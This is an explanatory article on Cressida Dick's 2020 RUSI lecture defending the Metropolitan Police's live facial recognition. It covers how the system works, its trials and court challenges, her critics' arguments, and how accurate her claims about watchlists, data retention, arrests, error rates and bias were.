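# Cressida Dick's 2020 RUSI speech defending the Metropolitan Police's use of live facial recognition

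## What was the Met doing with live facial recognition when Dick spoke?

Dame Cressida Dick, Commissioner of London's Metropolitan Police (the Met), gave the first Annual Security Lecture at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence and security think tank, on 24 February 2020. She used part of it to defend live facial recognition (LFR), software that compares the faces of people passing a camera, in real time, with a list of people the police are looking for. She dismissed its critics as inaccurate or ill-informed. She also asked for a specific law to govern LFR, Dearden (2020) reported the following week in *Facial recognition technology scans 13,200 people in London*.

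The Met polices all of London except the City, the old financial district. It had tested LFR since 2016 and began regular operational use only thirteen days before the lecture. The Met deployed LFR only three times in 2020, compared with 231 times in 2025, according to *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* (Garbett, 2026). Zoë Garbett opposes the technology and is a Green member of the London Assembly, the elected body that scrutinises the Mayor.

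### How live facial recognition works

A deployment begins with a watchlist, the set of images that the software compares with every passing face. Officers compile a new one each time, largely from police records such as custody photographs. Each entry also includes the person's name, their date of birth and the reason the police want to find them. Officers load the list into the system from an encrypted memory stick no more than 24 hours before the deployment starts. The software then converts each image into a template, a numerical description of the face.

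Cameras then stream video of the street to the same software, which picks out each face, computes a template for it and compares that template with those on the watchlist. Each comparison produces a similarity score, and a score above a threshold chosen by the police triggers an alert. The College of Policing's *Live facial recognition*, guidance for forces in England and Wales, sets out the same sequence.

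An alert indicates only a possible match. It shows the street and watchlist images side by side, on a screen in a control room or on an officer's handheld device. An officer judges whether the likeness is good enough to justify approaching the person, and any stop usually starts with questions to establish who they are.

The system makes a template of the face of everyone who walks through the cameras' field of view, whether or not the police are looking for them. Templates are biometric data, which British data protection law treats as sensitive. The Metropolitan Police's *Data Protection Impact Assessment* sets out the rules for handling them. The Met's head of intelligence and its data protection officer signed it on 10 February 2020, the day before the first operational deployment. If a face causes no alert, the system deletes the template immediately. After an alert, the Met deletes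 the personal data within 31 days unless it needs them for an investigation or a complaint. The same 31-day limit applies to the ordinary video from the cameras, so a passer-by could remain on the recording for a month even if the system deleted their template immediately.

A lower threshold catches more of the wanted people who walk past, but it also produces more false alerts for people who resemble them. The Metropolitan Police set theirs so that fewer than one passer-by in 1,000 would cause a false alert, and accepted that the system would miss people on the watchlist about a quarter of the times they passed. *MPS announces operational use of live facial recognition* (Thompson, 2020) reports that a slightly lower success rate, 70 per cent, was given when the rollout was publicly announced.

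Suppose 10,000 people pass the cameras and four of them are on the watchlist. At the rates in the Met's assessment, the system would find about three of the four and could also raise nearly ten false alerts. Most of the alerts would then be wrong, even with a false alert rate below one in 1,000. The rate is so low because it divides the false alerts by everyone scanned, and almost everyone scanned is not on the watchlist.

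### The trials and the campaign against them

The Met first tried LFR on the public at the Notting Hill Carnival, a street festival in west London, in August 2016, and went back with it the next year. In November 2017 it used the system at the Remembrance Sunday ceremony in Whitehall. Seven more test deployments followed:

- the docks at Hull, to help Humberside Police, in June 2018
- Stratford in east London, by the Westfield shopping centre, in June and again in July 2018
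- Soho, on two consecutive days in December 2018
- Romford town centre, in January and February 2019

The list comes from the *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology* (Fussey and Murray, 2019), usually known as the Essex report. Pete Fussey, a sociologist, and Daragh Murray, a human rights lawyer, both of the University of Essex, studied the last six of the ten deployments with the Met's cooperation. They thought it "highly possible" that a court would find the trials unlawful.

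"Trial" was a loose description, because the watchlists held people the police were actually looking for, nearly all the passers-by had not volunteered, and officers stopped and arrested people. The London Policing Ethics Panel, an independent body that the Mayor set up to advise him, pointed out that the Met could have measured the system's accuracy in a simulation with people who had agreed to take part. The Met ran one trial with a watchlist made up only of volunteers, in April 2019, but that was after the ten public trials, and its evaluators told the Essex researchers that it offered limited lessons for real policing.

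That may well be right about the policing, but mixing the two purposes created a problem with consent. Walking around the cameras is how someone declines to take part in the research, but it can look suspicious to a police officer looking for wanted people. Fussey and Murray also found that avoiding the cameras meant crossing the road at some sites and walking an extra 18 minutes at another.

Two campaign groups, Big Brother Watch and Liberty, sent people to almost every trial deployment, where they saw many of the stops. Big Brother Watch, whose director was Silkie Carlo, is a civil liberties group that campaigns against surveillance. Liberty is an older and broader civil rights organisation. Both groups also supported court cases.

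Big Brother Watch and Jenny Jones, a Green member of the House of Lords, issued a High Court claim against the Met in July 2018. They asked for permission to seek judicial review, in which a court examines whether a public body has acted lawfully. Leigh Day's *Big Brother Watch and Baroness Jenny Jones begin landmark legal challenge* (2018), an announcement by the claimants' solicitors, names the defendants as the Home Secretary, Sajid Javid, and Dick herself as Commissioner. The claimants relied on Articles 8, 10 and 11 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protect private life, free expression and freedom of assembly. They objected to the scanning of crowds and to who might be on the watchlists. Big Brother Watch understood that past lists had included protesters, football fans and people with mental health problems who had no criminal history. The challenge was still open when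 the Met began operational use. Liberty backed Ed Bridges, a Cardiff man who sued South Wales Police over its use of LFR. He lost in the High Court in September 2019 and was appealing when Dick spoke.

### What Dick had said before

Dick joined the police in 1983, on foot patrol in the West End, and later became the first woman to lead the Met. By the time of the RUSI lecture, she had been defending LFR in public for more than eighteen months.

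Dick answered questions about LFR at the London Assembly in July 2018. She argued that if the police could lawfully use a technology, with safeguards, to look for a small list of people wanted for serious violence, the public would expect them to find out whether it worked. She also said, "I'm not expecting it to result in lots of arrests." The Green Assembly member Siân Berry asked whether she was comfortable using LFR while its legal position was unsettled. Dick said she was "completely comfortable" and that the trial would continue. The exchange appears in the CCTV User Group's *London's top cop isn't expecting facial recognition tech to result in 'lots of arrests'* (2018), a repost of an article from the technology site The Register.

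Later that year she gave the Vincent Briscoe lecture, an annual security lecture at Imperial College London. According to Brogan's *London Police Commissioner talks digital policing at annual Imperial lecture*, LFR was one of several examples she used, alongside drones and portable fingerprint scanners, and she called for a national debate on the ethics of police use of technology and personal data. Speaking about security and privacy, she said it was "never for the police to decide where the slider should sit," a remark her critics later quoted back at her.

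At a business conference in London in June 2019, Dick said people would want the police to use facial recognition if it was "properly overseen, properly thought about, properly circumscribed". She said most would want a technology that could stop a terrorist walking down the street, but added, "We're miles from that, by the way." *Public Expects Facial Recognition Policing, London's Top Officer Says* (Dunn, 2019) noted that the ethics panel reported the same day. The panel considered LFR acceptable only if the trials showed that it made policing significantly more effective.

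Dick had already appealed to public expectation and expressed confidence that the Met was acting within the law before she spoke at RUSI in February 2020. But she had then been defending an experiment, and by the time of the speech the Met was using live facial recognition operationally. At RUSI she also asked for legislation. In 2018 she had wanted a debate about where the limits should lie, while insisting that existing law was enough for the trials to continue.

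### From announcement to deployment

The Met announced the change on 24 January 2020, a month before the lecture. Assistant Commissioner Nick Ephgrave, who presented the plan, said the force had "a duty to use new technologies to keep people safe in London". Cameras would go to places where intelligence suggested that serious offenders were likely to be. Ephgrave added that LFR might also help to find missing children and vulnerable adults. According to Thompson, each deployment would last five or six hours and have its own watchlist of up to 2,500 people, mainly suspects in serious violence, gun and knife crime and child sexual exploitation. Thompson also reports that the Met would consult local communities beforehand, put up signs, give leaflets to passers-by and destroy each watchlist afterwards.

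The Met presented live facial recognition as an aid to ordinary police work. Officers already went out with descriptions of suspects to look for, and the system would merely give them a "prompt" that "that person over there may be the person you're looking for" (quoted in Sims, 2020, *Met begins operational use of Live Facial Recognition (LFR) technology*). The system used software from the Japanese company NEC. It would cover a small area and would not be connected to the city's CCTV, officers' body-worn cameras or number plate cameras.

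The internal documents allowed somewhat broader use than the announcement. The Metropolitan Police's *Equality Impact Assessment* listed people the force might seek, including anyone wanted for an imprisonable offence, though with a focus on serious crime, and people who had broken bail conditions or court orders. The system could hold 10,000 images. The data protection assessment allowed children on a watchlist, case by case, with legal advice and a senior officer's specific authority for any child under 13.

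Two official watchdogs reacted with some caution. Ephgrave had said that the High Court's ruling on South Wales Police gave the Met a "strong legal mandate". Paul Wiles, the Biometrics Commissioner, replied that the decision depended on how South Wales had used its system, and that Bridges was appealing against the ruling. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, acknowledged that the Met was taking steps to reduce intrusion but repeated its call for a binding statutory code. Both responses are in Biometric Update's *Biometrics and Information Commissioners criticize live facial recognition deployment across London*.

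The first operational deployment was on Tuesday 11 February, outside Stratford station. From 11am to 4.30pm, cameras on a police van scanned people in a busy pedestrian area between the station, the bus stops and two shopping centres. Dearden (2020) reported the next day, in *Met Police's first facial recognition deployment in London results in no arrests*, that the system had raised no alerts, correct or false, and had led to no arrests. Acting Chief Inspector Chris Nixon, who spoke for the operation, described the public's response as "overwhelmingly positive". Big Brother Watch said that people it spoke to felt watched and targeted, and called the day a "shocking waste of police time and public money".

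In early March, the Met reported scanning 4,600 faces against a watchlist of more than 5,800 people. The list was more than twice the size announced in January. Its size also fits poorly with the assessment signed the day before, in which the Met said it expected that watchlists would not typically exceed the "low thousands" and promised to keep each as small as it could.

The absence of alerts is harder to interpret. Perhaps nobody on the watchlist walked past that day, or somebody did and the system missed them, as the Met expected it to do about one time in four. Carlo thought the technology "clearly isn't working". On false alerts, the result is modest evidence in the Met's favour, since its stated limit would have allowed up to four among 4,600 people.

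Berry, who had questioned Dick in 2018, went to Stratford to watch. She objected that people were in view of the cameras before they could see the signs. "There isn't an opportunity to opt out," she said. The Met maintained that the deployment was clearly signposted. The signs had mostly been better placed in the trials, where the Essex researchers found that a person standing at a sign was still out of the cameras' range, except on one morning in Soho.

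Berry's larger complaint was about broken promises. On the day of the January announcement, she wrote in *Met facial recognition roll out is yet another infringement of basic rights* that Dick and the Deputy Mayor had assured her in 2019 that the Met would not deploy LFR unless it could overcome the ethical and legal barriers. The Mayor, Sadiq Khan, had told her in August 2019 that he would "ensure the panel's recommendations are addressed before further deployment". She repeated the charge on the morning of the Stratford deployment in the London Assembly's *Met facial going live today 'yet another infringement of basic rights'* (2020), where she also cited Dick's remark about the slider.

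The Met said its new guidance complied with the panel's "key" recommendations, which is a weaker claim than the Mayor's promise. The panel's demand for proof that LFR made policing significantly more effective was hard to meet after trials that had led to eight arrests in three years. The two sides disagreed about whether any legal barriers remained. The Met took the High Court's ruling as settling the matter, while Berry wanted new regulation first.

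The Met tried again on 20 February at Oxford Circus, in the West End, but called off the deployment because of a technical fault. Stratford was therefore the only operational deployment the Met had completed when Dick gave her lecture four days later.

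## What did Dick argue at RUSI, and how did critics answer her reasoning?

The lecture also launched a study of police algorithms, which RUSI had published the day before. Alexander Babuta, a research fellow at RUSI, wrote it with Marion Oswald, a legal scholar at Northumbria University. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), the government's advisory body on data and artificial intelligence, had commissioned the study for a review of bias in algorithms.

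RUSI's *Data Analytics and Algorithms in Policing in England and Wales* is about software that helps the police interpret data, make operational decisions or make predictions. Babuta and Oswald consulted 69 people, including senior officers, regulators and civil society groups. They did not directly study LFR, fingerprints or DNA, though they thought many of the same data protection and human rights issues would arise. The study therefore gave Dick no direct evidence for or against LFR.

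Babuta and Oswald, who studied other police software, found that forces often developed algorithms without robust evidence that they worked or were worth the money, according to Police Professional's *‘Ethical oversight needed’ for police data analytics* (2020). They also found too little evidence to tell whether the algorithms in use in England and Wales were racially biased. The researchers wanted the police chiefs' council and the Home Office to write national guidelines, each force to assess a project's legality, accuracy and usefulness before starting it, and the police inspectorate to check compliance.

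Dick agreed with much of this. Professional Security reported that she wanted "some kind of code of conduct" for police technology and thought an inspection regime was probably necessary. She also asked for legislation, which went further than the guidance Babuta and Oswald had asked for, and she was much more confident than they were that the technology would help.

### A lecture about police technology in general

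Dick discussed LFR late in the lecture. According to Wired-Gov's *Met Police Commissioner Outlines the Met's Transformation Vision* (2020), she first described how tools such as number plate readers had improved policing since the 1980s. She then turned to the Met's priorities, including violent crime, and praised body-worn video as a way to gather evidence and raise public confidence.

Dick preferred the term "augmented intelligence" to artificial intelligence, because she wanted tools that would help officers decide but leave the final decision to them. Blue Line Jobs' *Commissioner backs new legislative framework on artificial intelligence* lists several tools that the Met was using or exploring. Machine translation could sort through seized material in a city with more than 300 languages. Speech analytics might pick out the most urgent calls to the police, and job applicants could already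 ask chatbots questions. Dick presented LFR as another such tool and credited the trials with eight arrests that probably would not have happened otherwise.

Several of Dick's arguments are persuasive about police technology in general but weaker when applied to live facial recognition. Few people object to the police translating messages on a seized phone, but scanning everyone who walks past a station is more controversial.

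### Criminals' technology and the history of fingerprints

One of Dick's arguments was about keeping up with criminals, who she said "normally make powerful use of the digital world" (Thompson, 2020, *MPS commissioner calls for legal framework on police use of AI*). She asked why the police should not have cutting-edge technology too, if they could use it as "a force for good".

This argument is hard to dispute for online fraud. But a man carrying a knife past Stratford station gets no advantage from digital technology that a face-scanning camera would cancel out. LFR might still help catch him, but the case for it has to rest on how well it works. Dick's critics doubted that the police would use it as a force for good.

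Dick had made a similar complaint in 2018, when she said that the police were not working in an "enabling environment" and that the "bad guys" had time to catch up. In response, Carlo agreed that the Home Office had failed to lead, but thought this had left the police "dangerously unleashed rather than hamstrung", Biometric Update reported. The Met ran ten public trials without a specific law governing the technology, which supports Carlo's view.

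Dick also said that the public had at first worried about fingerprints, DNA and CCTV, and that all of them had since proved their value. According to notes on the lecture that Big Brother Watch (2020) published the same day, she said the police had initially relied on common law for these methods too. The group also quoted her as saying that "sometimes you don't know what the public will support until you try it".

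Dick's examples were all successes, which weakens this argument. Her successor Sir Mark Rowley gave a similar history in June 2026 but included a failure. In the 19th century, Scotland Yard experimented with plaster casts of executed criminals' heads because it believed that skull shape revealed criminality. In *The Commissioner's full speech on the Met's use of technology*, Rowley concluded that a new technology becomes indispensable "when it is used responsibly and proves its worth". His version is stronger because early public unease does not show whether a technology will succeed like fingerprinting or fail like the casts. Infosecurity Magazine's *Met Police Boss Slams Facial Recognition Critics* pointed out that RUSI's own researchers had called in September 2019 for "systematic investigation of claimed benefits and drawbacks" before full-scale deployment of police algorithms.

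The history of police DNA use also supports Dick's argument less than she implied. Wiles, the Biometrics Commissioner, said in *Leeds lecture Paul Wiles*, a talk he gave in the same month as Dick's, that the Home Office set up the national DNA database in 1995 and that digital matching then removed many of the old limits on police searches. In 2008 the European Court of Human Rights ruled in *S and Marper v United Kingdom* that Britain had breached the right to private life by keeping the DNA and fingerprints of people who had not been convicted. Parliament restricted the practice in 2012. The police could continue to use DNA, but within limits set by judges and legislators, and many of Dick's critics wanted roughly the same for LFR.

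The comparison also leaves out a difference in whom the police examine. They take fingerprints and DNA mainly from people they have arrested. Ordinary CCTV only records passers-by, whereas LFR takes biometric data from all of them. "Never before have citizens been subjected to identity checks without suspicion," Carlo had said at a deployment the week before, in remarks The National included in its report of the lecture. "Identity checks" slightly overstates it, because the system does not identify passers-by unless they resemble someone on the watchlist. But she was right that the police had no reason to suspect nearly everyone whose face they compared.

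### Who has to justify what

Dick said it was for critics to justify to the victims of those crimes why the police should not use technology "lawfully and proportionally" to catch the people who had harmed them.

Human rights law requires the state to justify interfering with private life. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights allows a public authority to interfere for purposes such as preventing crime. But as Walawalkar (2020) noted in *Cressida Dick’s Facial Recognition Remarks ‘Misleading And Dangerous’*, published by the human rights news site EachOther, the interference must have a basis in law, be "necessary in a democratic society" and be proportionate. British courts generally ask whether the aim is important enough to limit a right, whether the measure helps to achieve it, whether something less intrusive would do, and whether the benefit outweighs the harm to the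 people affected.

Nobody disputed that the suffering of victims makes catching violent criminals important, but that suffering does not show that scanning crowds catches many such criminals, or that officers could not find the same people less intrusively. Dick's wording also assumed that the Met was using LFR lawfully and proportionately, which she needed to prove because her critics disputed it.

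Babuta and Oswald had raised a related doubt about other police software. All the officers they interviewed described austerity as the main reason for developing it, according to Computer Weekly's *Police algorithms need national guidance ‘as a matter of urgency’*. The researchers suggested that a tool might not count as "necessary" if a force with more resources could have solved the problem less intrusively. A court might not accept this, since police have to work within their budgets. But it was still a fair question to put to Dick, because she talked about rising demand and reduced resources.

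After South Wales Police won in the High Court, the data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (2019), warned that the ruling was not a "blanket authorisation" for LFR. It also asked police forces to explain more in their data protection assessments.

Dick's challenge makes more sense as politics than as law. Refusing a useful tool has downsides, and it is fair to ask opponents of the cameras to defend their position to someone attacked by a man the cameras would have caught. But the Met would still have to make its own case for the cameras first.

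### Privacy against a knife

In the most quoted passage of the lecture, Dick gave her view "as a member of public". She said that in an age of Twitter, Instagram and Facebook, any concern about the cameras scanning her face without storing it felt "much, much, much smaller" than the expectation of being kept safe from "a knife through the chest". *Cressida Dick*, a Press Association report in the Guernsey Press, includes replies from Carlo and from Hannah Couchman, a policy and campaigns officer at Liberty.

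Carlo called it "magical thinking" to suggest that facial recognition could solve London's problem with knife crime. Dick had not claimed quite that much. Professional Security reported that she described LFR as "a small step" in support of the Met's efforts against violence. Even so, her comparison should include the knife only if the cameras prevent some stabbings, and she cited the eight arrests from the trials without saying that any of them had prevented one.

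She also compared one person's scan with one person's death, and almost anyone would accept the scan. But the Met has to scan thousands of people for each arrest, and an arrest does not necessarily prevent an attack. The relevant comparison is between the total intrusion on everyone scanned and the number of attacks this prevents. That comparison might still support Dick's position, because many people would accept a hundred thousand scans to prevent one killing, but it requires an estimate of how many attacks LFR prevents, which her example does not provide.

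Her mention of social media also does little to support her argument. People choose to post photographs of themselves, and Instagram has no power to arrest them. She was describing only how the two concerns felt to her, though Infosecurity Magazine took her to mean that privacy rights had changed in the age of social media.

Couchman replied that wanting to go about your business anonymously "does not make you worthy of police suspicion". She argued on Twitter, as Walawalkar reported, that LFR makes people less safe by "handing extraordinary power to the state to control our movements and behaviour". She was particularly worried that its use at protests and in stations and shopping centres might change where people go and whom they go with.

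This objection is stronger than discomfort at being scanned once, because it concerns what a government could do if it scanned people everywhere. It is also more speculative, because a police van outside one station for a few hours cannot control many people's movements, and Couchman was describing what could follow if the police used LFR widely. Dick's comparison was about a single scan, so it did not address that possibility.

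Someone asked her about China, and whether other countries were using facial recognition in the right way. By Big Brother Watch's account, she replied that there were three approaches to data, namely commercialisation, protection and exploitation. She said it was good that Britain did protection, but that the police must also "be in the exploitation business". In policing, "exploitation" usually just means making full use of data, as it did when Rowley used the word in 2026, though it sounds sinister out of context. The greater weakness of her answer, as the group recorded it, is that she did not say where other countries had gone wrong or what would stop Britain from doing the same.

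### Do only criminals gain if the police hold back?

Dick said that "the only people who benefit" when the police forgo lawful and proportionate use of technology are criminals, rapists, terrorists and others who want to harm the public. According to Thompson, she thought the police could either shun technology that helps to solve crime, leaving the public "rightly indignant", or use it proportionately.

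Couchman's points about anonymity answer this too. When the police don't use the cameras, passers-by who would rather not be scanned gain something, and so does anyone officers would have stopped after a false alert. These gains may be small beside the harm a violent offender does, but they go to people who have done nothing wrong. Dick's two choices also left out options that many of her critics preferred, such as waiting for legislation or setting tighter limits on the watchlists.

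Her examples do little to support the claim as it applies to LFR. She imagined an algorithm that spots signs of terrorist planning among people "under authorised surveillance", another that finds a potential serial rapist in material the police already hold, and a machine that improves the disclosure of evidence. She thought "almost all citizens" would want the police to use such tools, and she may well have been right. But none of them involves taking biometric data from a crowd. In the first case the police already have authority to watch the people concerned, and in the others they would be searching their own records or preparing evidence for court. A person could therefore welcome all three and still oppose LFR.

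### The charge that critics were ill-informed

Dick said her critics were the loudest voices in the debate and were "sometimes" highly inaccurate or highly ill-informed, a slightly milder remark than the headlines suggested. She then went through what she called "pervasive myths" about the Met's use of live facial recognition, according to Computer Weekly's *Met Police chief backs legislative framework for police tech*.

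Couchman replied that the campaigners had read every document the Met had released, and that the documents "only add to our concerns". She accused Dick of "scaremongering and deriding criticisms" instead of engaging with them. Carlo said Dick had used "life or death equations" to dismiss human rights concerns, tactics to expect from politicians but not from a police chief. Big Brother Watch complained of unfounded accusations of "fake news", a phrase that seems to have been the group's own.

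The complaint about Dick's tone is partly fair. She wanted the public to trust her force with a new power, which gave her particular reason to answer objections carefully, and her talk of rapists and terrorists made opposition sound like indifference to victims. But her critics also used strong language, and the complaint about tone does not settle whether she was right about their accuracy.

Some of the technology press was sceptical too. Silicon UK's *Met Boss* quoted Dick at length and then questioned whether facial recognition worked. However, several of its examples concerned other systems, including the FBI's algorithms and a mask that had fooled an iPhone, and are weak evidence about the software the Met was using.

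### Asking for a law while using the system

Dick said that the police should not decide "where the boundary lies" between privacy and security, which was close to her remark about the slider in 2018. She now concluded that the government should bring in "an enabling legislative framework", after a public consultation and a debate in Parliament, to set out how the police should and should not use new technology. "Give us the law and we'll work within it," she said. She welcomed the Conservatives' 2019 election promise of a "strict legal framework".

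Thompson, writing for the trade magazine Police Professional, led with this request, as did ITPro's *London police chief calls for AI legal framework*. Most of the national headlines that Big Brother Watch collected were about Dick's defence of LFR or her attack on its critics.

Carlo objected that "it seems to be police, not parliament, who are now making policy decisions." Computer Weekly made a similar objection, noting that the Met had begun operational use without the binding code that the Information Commissioner's Office wanted. Tony Porter, the Surveillance Camera Commissioner, had called the absence of a law "unacceptable" in June 2019, according to the Greater London Authority.

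Strictly speaking, Dick's position was consistent. She believed the legal basis for LFR was already "very strong", and she wanted legislation so that the police would have "the country's support". A police force can think it is acting lawfully and still want clearer rules. Some evidence also suggested that a law could be "enabling", as she put it. In CDEI's *What next for police technology and ethics?* (2020), Lara Macdonald reported that some forces were worried about adopting data tools because they were unsure of the legal position.

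Dick's view that Parliament should draw the boundary is harder to reconcile with what the Met was doing. Until Parliament acted, the Met itself was deciding whom to put on a watchlist, where to put the cameras and how many false alerts to accept. It could have paused operational use while it waited. By using the word "enabling", Dick also assumed that Parliament would say yes, and Parliament finds it harder to refuse a practice that the police have already established. Her comment about not knowing what the public will support "until you try it" suggests that she saw early use as a way of finding out, which leaves Parliament to ratify the result.

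Rowley later gave the best argument for using the technology before Parliament had legislated, though he was arguing against waiting for new laws and Dick had asked for one. "We cannot legislate for every incremental development in technology," he said in 2026, because Parliament is too slow. Liberty (2026) responded by asking why the Met was expanding its use of such tools before a dedicated law existed, a question Dick had also faced. Rowley is surely right about minor software updates, but by February 2020 the Met had been testing LFR in public for three and a half years, and Dick herself thought it important enough for Parliament to debate.

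Some researchers have since taken positions between Dick's and her opponents'. Isabella Duan argued in a December 2020 working paper that the police needed stronger safeguards to avoid undermining trust in a technology that might help them later, according to the Bennett School of Public Policy (2020). Carlo had also warned that LFR could erode trust, but she opposed its use altogether. Asress Gikay of Brunel Law School later argued in *The Cambridge Law Journal* for gradual changes to existing law rather than a complete ban, according to Brunel University's *Policy paper*.

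Macdonald's response for the CDEI, which did not mention live facial recognition, was the warmest from outside the police. She endorsed humans and machines working in partnership, and called Dick's statement that the police should not set the boundary "crucial". She wanted a transparent public debate about where that boundary should lie.

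## Were the facts she gave about the system correct?

Some of Dick's claims about the system hold up well, but others were wrong or stated with more confidence than the evidence supported. The claims matter because she offered them as reasons to trust the Met with the system. She also accused her critics of getting their facts wrong. Big Brother Watch replied the same day, asking "Who's ill-informed?" and saying that she had herself got a fact wrong about who was on the watchlists.

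### Who was on the watchlists

Infosecurity Magazine reported that Dick said the Met's watchlists included only people wanted for serious crimes. The Met's own rules were broader and covered any imprisonable offence, which in England includes shoplifting. Its data protection assessment also provided for searches for vulnerable adults and for missing people, whose families might supply the photographs.

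According to the Guernsey Press, Couchman went further and said that "anyone" could end up on a watchlist, even for police "intelligence interest". She may have been thinking of the High Court's ruling on South Wales Police. The judges called it "misconceived" to limit facial recognition to serious crimes, and accepted that a force might sometimes use it to find people "simply of possible interest" for intelligence. The Metropolitan Police cited both points in its equality assessment. Liberty was right that the rules did not require suspicion of a crime, but "anyone" is an overstatement, because officers had to show that each inclusion was necessary and proportionate.

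Dick's claim was false as a statement of the Met's policy, but it may have been closer to the truth about the lists the Met actually compiled. In May 2019 the force said the watchlists in its final trials held only people wanted for violence-related offences, according to Parikiaki's *London Policing Ethics Panel final report on the Met's trial* (2019). The Stratford list of February 2020 was much longer, though. Its 5,800 entries equalled about two fifths of the roughly 14,000 people the Met was seeking at any one time, which makes it less likely that every entry concerned a serious crime.

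### Whether the Met stored people's faces

Wired-Gov's summary of the lecture includes the claim that LFR "does not store your biometric data". This was correct for nearly everyone who walked past the cameras, since the system kept no biometric template unless it raised an alert. But Dick also spoke of "my image" passing through the system "and not being stored", which was wrong because the Met could keep the video for 31 days.

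The claim was also wrong for people the system flagged by mistake, because the same limit applied to their biometric data. An officer who stopped them might also take their name, address and date of birth.

Couchman objected to the taking of the data, saying in remarks quoted by Walawalkar that even people on no watchlist had theirs "snatched". The Information Commissioner's Office agreed that making a template counts as sensitive processing whether or not it matches anyone. Deleting templates quickly is a safeguard because it limits what the police can do with them later, but it doesn't address objections to the scan itself.

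### The eight arrests

According to Thompson, Dick said that the trials had led to the arrest of eight wanted people whom the Met would otherwise have been "very unlikely to identify". The number is about right. The Met later reported that people had passed the cameras about 180,000 times during its trials, and that officers had engaged with 27 people, confirmed ten alerts as correct and made nine arrests or taken other action. Eight arrests is about one for every 22,500 times someone passed the cameras.

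The Essex report also contains the number eight, but it refers to alerts that an identity check proved correct. According to Fussey and Murray's case-by-case tables, officers arrested seven of those eight people. The eighth, stopped in Romford, was no longer wanted but was still on an out-of-date watchlist. In Soho, officers also arrested a person whom the system had matched to the wrong watchlist entry. That person was wanted for something else, which would not have qualified them for the list. If Dick meant these eight arrests, the software correctly identified only seven of the people arrested.

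Dick described all eight people as wanted for "having caused harm". One of the seven, also in Soho, told officers that the courts had already dealt with the offence on the watchlist. A check showed that the person was wanted for malicious communications, a lesser offence, and officers arrested them for that. This offence may have involved real harm, but it was not the serious violence the Met had used to justify the cameras.

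Nobody can tell from the trials whether the police would have caught these people anyway. Fussey and Murray found no clear plan for measuring how useful LFR was as a policing tool, because the Met had concentrated on technical performance. Dick was guessing, though reasonably, since no officer can memorise two thousand faces. LFR has since led to far more arrests, over 2,000 from the start of 2024 according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met to announce ambitious plans to scale drones, LFR and AI*, published in 2026. That is good evidence that LFR can find wanted people in large numbers, but it doesn't show how many of them ordinary policing would have found.

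### How "one in 1,000" and "eight out of 42" can both be true

The Met said its system raised a false alert only once in every 1,000 times. The Essex researchers could confirm only eight of 42 alerts, or 19 per cent. Both figures can be correct, because the Met divided false alerts by all people scanned, while the Essex researchers divided confirmed alerts by all alerts.

Take a crowd of 10,000 again, but with ten wanted people in it. A system that finds 70 per cent of them and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others raises seven correct alerts and about ten false ones, so 41 per cent of its alerts are right. In general, if *N* people pass, *w* of them are on the watchlist, and the system flags a proportion *t* of those and a proportion *f* of everyone else, then:

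share of alerts that are correct = *wt* / (*wt* + (*N* − *w*)*f*)

The share of alerts that are correct depends heavily on *w*, the number of wanted people who walk past. With the same software and the same crowd, it falls to about 7 per cent if *w* is one and rises to 88 per cent if *w* is a hundred. A low share can therefore mean that the software is poor or that few wanted people came by. The Met's figure is the better guide to a passer-by's risk of a false alert, but an officer deciding whether to stop someone needs to know the share of alerts that are correct.

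The system raised 46 alerts during the six deployments in the Essex study. Fussey and Murray set aside three that came before officers were in position and one that repeated an earlier match, which left 42. Officers rejected 16 of these as not credible and tried to stop the people flagged by the other 26, but lost four of them in the crowd. Of the 22 people they stopped, 14 (64 per cent) had been wrongly identified and eight correctly.

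A month before the lecture, Big Brother Watch (2020) described the system as "81% inaccurate", a figure obtained by subtracting the 19 per cent from 100. The Essex researchers did not go that far. They called eight alerts "verifiably correct" and warned that nobody had checked the identities behind the 16 that officers rejected. Many of those 16 alerts were surely wrong, and in at least two the software had matched people to someone of the wrong sex. But in Romford, staff in the van rejected an alert that proved correct when officers on the street stopped the person anyway. Thompson (2019), in *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases*, reported that the researchers had found four out of five of the people identified to be innocent, but the researchers had not established this.

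The Met went back to Oxford Circus later in the week of Dick's lecture. According to Big Brother Watch, the cameras scanned 8,600 faces and the system raised seven false alerts and one correct one. That is one false alert for about every 1,230 people, which is within the Met's limit, but only one alert in eight was correct. The group complained that the Met's choice of measure made LFR look much more accurate than it was. The measure is standard and the Met calculated it properly, but a listener who heard "one in 1,000" could easily have concluded that the police almost never stopped the wrong person, when most of the stops in the Essex study were mistaken.

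The error rates have since fallen sharply. In its report on the year to September 2025, the Met counted more than three million faces and about 2,000 alerts, ten of them false. That is one false alert for roughly every 300,000 faces, and more than 99 per cent of alerts were correct. Newer software and higher thresholds probably account for much of the change, and longer watchlists would also have raised the share of correct alerts. The critics' argument about accuracy was good in 2020 but is now weak on either measure.

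### Ethnic bias

Dick said that some "cheap algorithms" had an ethnic bias but "ours doesn't". She said the system's only bias was that it was slightly worse at identifying wanted women than wanted men. According to Wired-Gov's summary, the absence of ethnic bias was "proven".

One of the Met's two grounds for this was testing by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which evaluates facial recognition software from around the world. NIST had called the NEC-3 algorithm "on many measures, the most accurate" it had evaluated, and the Met took the results to show that the algorithm's false alert rates were also stable across demographic groups. However, an algorithm can be highly accurate overall and still be less accurate for some groups. Fussey and Murray had also warned that good results on standardised photographs may not carry over to live video of a crowd.

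In its own trials, the Met found no statistically significant difference between ethnic groups, meaning that any difference was small enough to be due to chance. But a small trial can easily miss a real difference. The Met also acknowledged in its equality assessment that the trials used older software than it adopted for operational use. The finding about women came from the same trials, so Dick had no good basis for presenting it as a fact about the current system either. Colleagues in the Met suggested that the finding arose because women change their appearance more, for example with make-up, or hide their faces more under hoods and umbrellas.

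The Met was more cautious with a technical audience at a NIST conference in 2020, where it said that a bench test of its algorithm for live use was not feasible and that it still planned further testing. Dick could fairly say that the signs were encouraging, but "proven" was wrong. South Wales Police lost on a similar point that August, when the Court of Appeal found that it had not done enough to check its software for bias.

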